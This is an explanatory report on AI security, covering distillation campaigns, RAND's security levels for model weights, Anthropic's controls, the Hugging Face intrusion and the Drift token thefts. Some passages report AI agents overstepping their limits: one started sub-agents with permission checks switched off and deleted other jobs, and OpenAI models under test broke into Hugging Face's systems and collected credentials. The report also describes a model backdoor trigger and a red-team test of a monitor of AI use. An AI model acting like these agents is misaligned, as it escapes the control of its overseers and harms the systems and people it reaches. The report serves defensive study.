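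On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The warning recommends defences but imposes no penalties, though US lawmakers were considering some, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's questions. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the accusations as an attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Martindale reports that China warned later that month of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

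The agencies' support strengthens Anthropic's case, but their document contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows almost any use. These details do not undermine the central accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on individual entries in the lists.

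### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google Threat Intelligence Group calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Critics reply that Google trained Gemini on other people's work without permission. Futurism's *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission* calls the complaint a double standard, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* makes a similar point about Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison weakens the US companies' moral position but doesn't settle whether their customers broke the rules.

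Opening accounts with false names and stolen cards is fraud, whatever the account holder does with the answers. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's complaint, if its account is accurate. A customer who uses a genuine account to train a rival model has broken a contract, and the provider can cancel the account or sue. But a company that buys old transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

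"Theft" is the hardest charge to support, because the provider still has its model after someone copies the answers. It is also doubtful that anyone owns most of what a model writes, since US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees, but that does not address the allegations about fraudulent accounts. A rival that studied a handful of Claude's answers to improve its own product would be competing normally, and nobody has drawn a clear line between that and 151 million exchanges.

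### How much the copier gains

The number of exchanges measures how much effort went into copying a model but not how much the copying helped. The US agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development and infer this partly from its scale. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but the executive summary and the section on DeepSeek do not estimate that cost. Just Security likewise concludes that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which leaves open how much came from copying.

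Published experiments show that the benefit of copying varies. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the results highly, but tests showed that the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

Distilling worked-out reasoning helped much more. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by its own R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers.

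By that measure, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be ample, at almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be about a fifth of that number of examples. These comparisons are rough, because a company discards many of the answers it collects and uses others only for grading. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

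A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the harvested answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data to run this test.

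## Protecting stored weights: RAND's five security levels

Someone who copies a model's weight files gets the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces, and can train away the restrictions its developer built in. Copying also costs far less than training. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

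RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, has become a common yardstick for how well developers protect these files. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the most capable attacker that a system could probably stop.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others included six government specialists, six people from the wider security industry and two experts on insider threats, meaning harm by people who have legitimate access.

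From interviews and published cases, RAND compiled 38 ways to reach the weights and grouped them into nine categories. These are unauthorised code; stolen credentials; flaws in the access control system; ways around that system; AI-specific attacks, including distillation and extraction of a model's last layer; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical access; the supply chain; and human intelligence, including bribery and extortion. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that used it, if several experts vouched for attacks that were never made public, or if most of those who commented thought the route was new but likely to work.

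RAND also divided attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states. The experts scored each route's feasibility for each class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences, so an attacker who tries many times has better odds. RAND placed each defence in the lowest security level where the route it blocks scored above 1 for that level's attackers. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for state attackers, so a company that worries only about criminals can skip defences against those eight.

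The scores are pooled expert judgements rather than measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND rounded the answers to what it calls a "center of mass" and set aside claims that known attacks contradicted. Experts in the later rounds saw the draft scores before commenting, which may have pulled their answers towards them.

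The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply chains and side channels, which are signals such as timing or radio leakage that reveal what a machine is doing. They also disagreed about how many attackers hold large stocks of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. They disagreed most about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 defences would stop everyone and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. The lower levels therefore have stronger expert support than SL4 and SL5.

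### Access control from SL1 to SL5

Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Main additions to access control | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, least privilege, a log of access | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, tracking of every copy | Not specified |
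| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few authorised people, narrow interfaces, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A company gets much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider. The access log helps investigators find out who opened the weight files, but only afterwards.

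At SL2, the developer gathers the weights onto a limited number of monitored servers, because it cannot protect copies it has lost track of. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, said in May 2025 that researchers' own machines, including laptops, still sometimes held weights. SL2 also requires hardware security keys for sensitive actions. These small devices complete a login only on the genuine site, so an attacker cannot use a fake login page to capture a code and reuse it. They do not stop an authorised employee from misusing their access, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

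SL3 addresses that risk by giving people the use of a model without its files. A researcher can send prompts or start further training through a narrow interface, but no command in the interface returns the weights. For the few jobs that need more, several people must approve the access. Anthropic outlined such a process in its October 2024 plans:

1. An engineer requests access, gives a reason and confirms the request with a hardware device.
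2. Another employee approves it.
3. The system grants the smallest set of permissions that will do the job, for a limited time.
4. Security staff and automated systems monitor what the engineer does with the weights.

An intruder who takes over one engineer's laptop must then deceive or recruit a second person. Under this rule, nobody has a permanent role like the one that let the shop's engineer reach the weights alone.

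The approval rule doesn't cover the serving software, which must load the weights whenever it starts, without a person approving each load. Someone who can change that software could make it send a copy elsewhere without requesting access. Anthropic's plan therefore combines approval with mandatory code review. Both checks depend on the second person reading what they approve, which is harder to ensure when requests arrive all day.

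At SL4, RAND assumes that attackers can break ordinary software, so hardware must enforce the most important limits. Confidential computing can keep weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. SL4 also adds measures such as a ban on personal devices near the weights and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

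SL5 keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. Engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and defined it cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

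A strong control in one category does not make up for a weak one in another. If a developer requires three approvals to access its main weight store but leaves an old copy of the weights on a test server, a thief can take the old copy.

### People and programs on the inside

RAND points out that a foreign agency's recruiters can hide who they are and choose a story that suits the target, so they do not need to find a disloyal employee. Someone who thinks AI companies should be more open might pass files to a supposed transparency campaigner. Another employee might believe a software company is paying them to try a new product. The most capable agencies can also train candidates for sensitive jobs years before they apply.

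RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Narrow interfaces ease this conflict because researchers who can do their work through them have less reason to ask for the weight files.

Thiergart argues that developers should treat their own AI systems as insiders too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident that supports this. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared. Its monitoring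 covered neither the employee nor the agents. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. It is unclear from the account whether the machines held weights. But RAND expects a log of all sensitive actions from SL2 upwards, so the incident still shows that a company with advanced protections can miss a basic one.

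### The arithmetic of an outbound limit

The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, whereas an API key fits in a text message. A developer can therefore slow the theft of weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the files contain *S* bytes and the limit is *R* bits per second, transferring a full copy takes at least *t* = 8*S*/*R* seconds.

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or 8 million seconds (about 93 days) at 1 megabit per second. The slower rate would give the security team about three months to notice a theft that could otherwise finish in one evening.

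These figures assume that the thief uses the whole allowance continuously, has no other way to get the files out and keeps them at full size. If the weights are 16-bit numbers, the thief can compress the files to a quarter of their size by rounding each weight to 4 bits, though this makes the model somewhat worse. The thief may also use only a tenth of the allowance so that the theft blends in with ordinary traffic.

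| Copy | 1 gigabit per second | 1 megabit per second | One-tenth of 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| Compressed to a quarter | 33 minutes | 23 days | 7.6 months |

A thief who copies the weights slowly is harder to spot but still has to stay under the limit. By the time the copy is complete, the developer may have released a better model, although the stolen one would still work. The limit slows a thief down only if it applies to the combined total of all outgoing data. A rule that blocks individual transfers above a certain size would not stop a thief who sends thousands of small ones.

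A model that serves the public needs a larger outbound allowance because it also has to send answers. If one server writes 5,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends 160 kilobits per second, and a terabyte would take 579 days to leave at that rate. But an intruder who controls 100 such servers could take a different hundredth of the files from each and finish in under six days. That would use the entire allowance and leave customers with no answers, so someone would notice quickly. Using only a tenth of the allowance would take 58 days.

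RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence that hardly affects legitimate work, and others said they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. Judging by the sums, both groups could be right about different systems. A very low limit can work for a store that only a few machines read from, but it would stop researchers who move large files all day from doing their work. A network limit also does not prevent someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

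### What the developers say they meet

Anthropic calls its current standard AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). When introducing it in May 2025, the company described more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. They included approval by two people for access to weights, a rule that employees' computers may run only approved programs, and preliminary limits on outbound data. The 2024 plans had also called for fake weight files as bait, since nobody has a legitimate reason to open them.

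The August 2026 risk report lists ten controls for weights, according to ai.rud.is. Besides the three above, they include hardware security keys, approved devices and locations, separated networks and central monitoring. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, which limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed the caveats from the public version, which does not identify the six. This hides weaknesses from attackers but also prevents outsiders from judging how much protection the controls provide.

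ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Both cover organised criminals and corporate spies, but SL3 also covers insiders such as disgruntled employees, while Anthropic has narrowed ASL-3's coverage of insiders. Its policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The August report also excludes states that attack with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no leading AI developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

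Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped some of its earlier promises to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that it may fall behind if competitors don't make the same promises, and that falling behind would be bad for safety.

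Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps ASL-3 as the company's own minimum. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could fully automate top research teams. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation if other developers do not. The company does promise to delay a model capable of automating AI research until it has a strong safety case, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

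This gap matters because of Anthropic's timetable. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it aims to complete most of a broad programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It expects to meet most of its goals by the time such models arrive, but the published dates leave room for the models to come first.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a list of security controls, rather than one of RAND's levels, for models rated High in a dangerous capability. If a model reached the higher rating of Critical, OpenAI would halt its development until the company had defined stricter controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons and SL4 for a model that could fully automate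 the work of Google's AI researchers. These levels were targets, and the framework did not claim that Google had already reached them.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels.

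### Who has checked

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's safety work, but the published reviews do not test whether someone could steal the weights. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

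The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. A trust that helps govern Anthropic can request a review at other times. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not cover whether the protections work.

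Readers therefore have much less evidence about ASL-3 than about WhatsApp's private AI processing. Anthropic lists the attackers it cannot stop, which makes its account more credible but does not show that ASL-3 stops the attackers it is meant to stop.

### Whether SL5 can protect a public model

A model on a completely isolated network cannot answer customers, so a public service needs at least one opening. Such a service might still reach SL5 because the opening could be very small. Customers send and receive text, and a specialised device could let only text through, at a fixed rate. RAND recommends developing something similar to a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key on request but never reveals it. An equivalent for AI would return answers but have no function that returns weights. RAND avoided measures that need new scientific research, so it regards most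 of the remaining work as engineering.

A model is much harder to seal off than a cryptographic key. A key is a short number used in a few fixed calculations, while a large model needs many processors and complex software that engineers keep changing, and an attacker could exploit any part. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a developer could serve a model at SL5 at all, and thinks that reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems and the government's help. Thiergart's task force of about 40 people is trying to make SL5 an option for US developers by 2028.

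Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the optimists' view that isolation looks practical for some work. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure lost productivity, and announced that it would deploy systems for answering requests in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also built a way to check that answers come from a particular set of weights, which helps against tampering. But the project did not focus on the corresponding physical security, and SL5 requires guards, inspections and supervised access. Nobody has yet shown that a public service could withstand a top-priority attack by a leading state.

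SL5 would burden researchers more than customers. Customers might get slower answers, because RAND wants every answer to take the same time so that response times don't leak information. Researchers would have to work under supervision and could not freely bring in data or software. Thiergart warns that the strict separation of information usual in US government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, government security clearances take too long, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. Anthropic tested its prototypes' effect on productivity but gave no figure in its October update.

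A developer could avoid some of these costs by applying the strictest protection only to its most dangerous model and not offering that model to the public. But it would then lose the income from what was probably its most expensive model to train.

### Known losses

The best-known leak of weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files online for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall them. RAND counts LLaMA among the most capable models of its time and mentions a second, arguable case from January 2024, when the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

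In both cases the developer had given outsiders the weight files, so the protection on its own servers could not prevent the leak. Offering access only through an endpoint would have prevented this kind of leak, but would also have stopped researchers from studying the weights. The LLaMA case is now mainly of historical interest, since Meta released its next generation of models for anyone to download.

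In 2026, extortionists broke into a healthcare company, stole its own model and drug research, and demanded money to keep them private, according to SiliconANGLE's report on Google's September threat study. Mandiant handled several such extortion cases in one quarter, at technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe. The thieves did not need to run the model to profit from it, so a company that trains a small model on its own data may be a target even if the model would be of little use to a foreign state.

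In the April 2026 incident with Claude Mythos Preview, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, according to the August risk report, as reported by ai.rud.is. The incident was not a theft of weights. Anthropic says it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

None of these cases shows a state stealing weights from a leading developer's own systems, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and copying files leaves the originals in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. The incentive to steal weights may also be growing. Anthropic argues that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft comparatively more attractive because they block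 easier ways to obtain a model's abilities.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

Linwei Ding, whose case people often cite as an example of AI theft, took trade secrets, not weights. US prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres. They said Ding pasted the information into a notes application on a work laptop, converted it to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. While Ding was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if Ding was there. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

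An outbound limit would not have helped, because a page of 3,000 characters is about 24,000 bits, which takes about a fortieth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. The badge record did not help either, because it showed where the badge was but not who carried it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

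The report lists 44 routes of theft and defines five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so securing one set of files is not enough. Someone can accidentally reveal an insight in a conference talk. The experts rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

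Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people or machines hold a complete insight. The lowest two levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification and an insider-threat programme. At the top two levels, a company might need shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on where its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

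A developer can protect its model weights and its insights at different security levels. It might protect the weights at SL4 but the insights only at SL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. However, someone who steals the weights can also learn from them some of the techniques used to produce the model.

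## The Hugging Face breach and the integrity of stored models

Hugging Face runs a website where people share models and datasets, and anyone can download the public ones. An intruder therefore has no need to steal a public model but might still want to alter it. Everyone who downloaded a popular model after such a change would run the altered version. In July 2026 an intruder got far enough into the company's systems to make this a real possibility.

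### From one dataset to the internal systems

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset. The company's servers process uploads automatically, and the dataset exploited two flaws to run the intruder's code on one of the servers. The intruder then took control of that server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and over a weekend moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work as one system). OpenAI has confirmed that its own models carried out the intrusion while under test.

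Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the intrusion into Hugging Face's infrastructure lasted about two and a half days, until staff cut off access on 13 July.

*Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the identity-security company Delinea, traces the credentials the intruder used. The processing program's settings contained cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The intruder used the password to read an internal database, and later read a single stored object that held 136 keys. One of these keys gave access to Hugging Face's private network. Another belonged to an internal connector. Hugging Face had used this same credential on many clusters, with full administrator rights, and it gave the intruder control of two clusters within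 one second.

Narrower permissions held. Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys, but the one object the intruder could read was enough. The shared connector also made it harder to tell which cluster had used the credential. Hugging Face had already dealt with a similar problem on the customers' side. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that, after an earlier breach, the company removed tokens shared by whole organisations from Spaces, its service for hosting applications, to trace activity better.

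Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of them. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian firm noze, explains that several tools produced warnings, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

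The investigators then used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and list the affected credentials, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs in-house.

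A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the intruder's disguised traffic, according to noze. Relying on that search could have left the intruder with working credentials, because a company can't revoke stolen keys it doesn't know about.

### One processing job, built two ways

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that programs that process datasets get almost no security scrutiny because companies treat them as routine infrastructure. These programs routinely open files from strangers, so they should hold few credentials, and those credentials should expire quickly and not work on any other system.

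Suppose a platform has a program that turns each uploaded dataset into a preview for its website. In a version with broad access, one long-running program handles every upload. It has a permanent database password and a storage key for all datasets, and it can connect to the internal network.

In the narrow version, a separate coordinator starts a new isolated worker for each upload. It gives the worker one token to read that upload and another to write its preview. Both tokens expire after 15 minutes, and the storage service accepts them only from that worker. The worker can connect to nothing else, and the coordinator deletes it when the job ends.

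A malicious upload that takes over the job would have very different results:

| | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Data the intruder can read | Every dataset, including private ones | The intruder's own upload |
| Data the intruder can change | Anything the password and key allow | The preview of that upload |
| Systems within reach | The internal network | The storage service |
| Use of copied credentials elsewhere | Until someone revokes them | None |
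| Clean-up | Replace the credentials and check every system they open | Delete the worker and the preview |

An intruder who sent 1,000 malicious uploads to the narrow version would control 1,000 workers but still see only those uploads. If a new worker takes three seconds to start and the platform handles 50,000 uploads a day, starting one for each upload adds a modest load of about 42 machine-hours a day.

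The narrow design has weak points. A large dataset may take more than 15 minutes to process, so the coordinator must be able to renew a token, and a fault in the renewal rule could let an intruder keep access. The coordinator is the most valuable target because it can issue tokens for any dataset, so it should handle only the upload's reference number and never open the file. The website must also treat the finished preview as untrusted because it is made from a stranger's file.

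Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on which programs its clusters will run. According to noze, it also stopped programs on its clusters from obtaining the credentials of the machines they run on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, least privilege and monitoring for service accounts that behave unusually.

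### How the company checked for changes

The intruder had gained write access to some of the company's source code, so Hugging Face could not assume that its software was intact. Its investigators found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated processes that build it. They also found that the hashes of published packages and container images (the bundles of software from which servers start) matched the expected values. The internal database's audit log showed no writes by the intruder, and records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying.

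In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described its images and packages as "verified clean", but said of public models, datasets and Spaces only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". The second statement is weaker because its value depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked and whether the logs would have recorded a change. Someone with administrator rights may be able to edit logs, so a reviewer would ask whether there was a copy of the logs that the intruder could not reach. Outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation, but the published findings are the company's own.

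The intruder's behaviour may also have limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, one of the report's authors, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command it sent to the cloud company's systems used a setting that only simulates the action. Another intruder with the same permissions might not have used that setting.

A reviewer should therefore establish separately what an intruder could read, what it could change, and whether any change reached users. Dubach recommends separating these questions in public accounts of the incident, and the distinction is equally useful when assigning permissions. Anyone may read a public model, so read permission reveals nothing secret, but write permission lets its holder affect every later download. Read permission on a private model is enough to copy the weights. The serving software needs to load those weights but not change them.

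A list of who can edit the model files may omit accounts that can change the deployed model indirectly. An account that can change the deployment pipeline can make it install different weights, even without permission to write to the model store. To test for this, the reviewer can create a dummy model and use each credential that should have only read access to try to replace it, first directly and then through the pipeline; any successful replacement is a finding.

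### Checking a model before it loads

People who download a model cannot rely on the platform's access rules alone. In March 2026, security agencies from eight countries, including the US National Security Agency, published revised advice on AI supply chains. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until tests show that it meets a basic level of security. The narrow processing job does this for every upload. TechInformed reports that the advice for models is to use integrity checks and a registry of verified versions.

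Suppose the online shop wants to download an open-weight model for its support chatbot. It could proceed like this:

1. The developer calculates a hash of the weight files and signs it with a private key.
2. The shop obtains the developer's public key from somewhere other than the download page.
3. The shop downloads the files, calculates the hash itself and compares the two values.
4. It uses the public key to verify the signature, and confirms that the signer is the developer it expected.
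5. It reads the provenance record, which describes where the model came from, and tests the model.
6. It stores the approved hash in its own registry. The serving software repeats the comparison at every start and refuses to load files that do not match.

The last step needs testing too, since a similar check in Meta's private processing system at first failed to stop the main service.

A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an intruder has no realistic chance of finding altered weights with the same hash. Replacing the hash is much easier. If the download page supplies both the files and the hash, an intruder who controls the page can change both, and the comparison will succeed. The shop's own registry prevents this for later downloads, but not for the first.

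The signature solves that problem, because the intruder cannot sign the new hash without the developer's private key. It works only if the shop checks the signer's name, because an intruder can create their own key and produce a valid signature with it.

Anyone who steals the developer's private key can sign anything in the developer's name. The July intruder obtained a comparable key, which Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and could then issue valid ones. Hugging Face replaced that key. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in a hardware security module. A model's signature also stays valid after someone discovers a flaw in the model, so the registry has to record which versions the organization still accepts.

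There appears to be no recent public count of how many shared models are signed. If the model the shop wants is unsigned, the shop can still compare hashes, but it has much weaker evidence of who made the files.

#### File formats that cannot run code

Hashes and signatures do not show whether a file is safe to open. Some model file formats can include code that runs when someone loads the file. The NCSC-NZ edition cites 2025 research that found people still uploading malicious files of this kind to popular sharing platforms, where security checks failed to flag them. Formats that store only weights avoid this problem. The agencies recommend using them wherever possible and say the disadvantages are rarely significant.

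A safe format protects only the loading of the weights. A model may come with an installation script or a program that prepares its input, and either could contain harmful code. An attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the weights for another program to extract later. In the July breach the intruder entered through a dataset, so a safe format for models would not have prevented it.

#### Provenance records

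A provenance record describes how a model came to exist, including the datasets and any earlier model its developer built on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that a working group of the G7 countries published a proposed minimum for such records on 12 May 2026. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components in a piece of software. The AI version has seven groups of entries, including how the developer produced the weights, where the data came from and which security measures apply.

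If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned (altered by an attacker to influence models trained on it), the shop can check the record to see whether its model is affected. But the developer writes the record and may leave out a dataset or not know that it was bad. The G7 entries are voluntary, and Allan Friedman, who formerly led the US government's work on these lists, considers many of them hard to measure or define consistently.

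A signed record can also be wrong from the start, because the signature only identifies who issued it and reveals later changes. In July CISA added a field for digital signatures to its minimum requirements for software lists. According to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026), the agency acknowledges that verifying a list's accuracy goes beyond those requirements.

### When the rightful owner signs a harmful model

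A harmful model can pass all these checks. A signature shows that the holder of the developer's key approved these exact files, but not that the developer is honest, that the training data was clean, or that no employee altered the weights before signing. The allied agencies likewise say that hashes and signatures verify a dataset against its source but cannot reveal changes made before publication.

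The hardest case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it otherwise works normally. Suppose the shop's model approves any refund when a message contains a certain three-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹² possible sequences. A million random test messages of 20 words each contain 18 million sequences, so they have about a 1 in 55,000 chance of including the trigger. The model could answer every test question correctly and still have the backdoor.

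The agencies recommend testing a model before use and again at intervals. Testing can reveal a general loss of quality or a change in how the model treats a whole category of requests, but it is much less reliable for detecting a rare trigger. They also suggest comparing models trained on different data. If two independently trained models receive the same customer message and only one approves a refund, the shop has reason to investigate. Running two models costs more, and the agencies accept that such methods may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

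An easier precaution is to limit what the model can do if it misbehaves. The refund service could reject any payment larger than the original order and require an employee's approval above $50, whatever the model writes. The backdoor would remain, and an attacker could still collect small refunds on genuine orders, but they could not use the trigger to get the rest of the shop's money.

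## Identities for AI agents: the NIST proposal and the Drift token thefts

An attacker can misuse an AI system's credentials without altering its model or sending it a message. In August 2025 an intruder did this with Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and the intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

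### What the stolen tokens opened

Drift used OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets one program use another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The user approves the connection once, and the program then receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens from anyone who presented them, so the thief could use them too.

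*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the thefts, which ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder copied data about users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a likely place to find such secrets because customers sometimes paste a password or key into a request for help.

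Google's written account says the thefts affected "numerous" corporate Salesforce systems but gives no total. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data could be lower.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift access and refresh token on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced the revocation that day but said little more until Google published its findings on 26 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens from a second connection, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product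 as potentially compromised.

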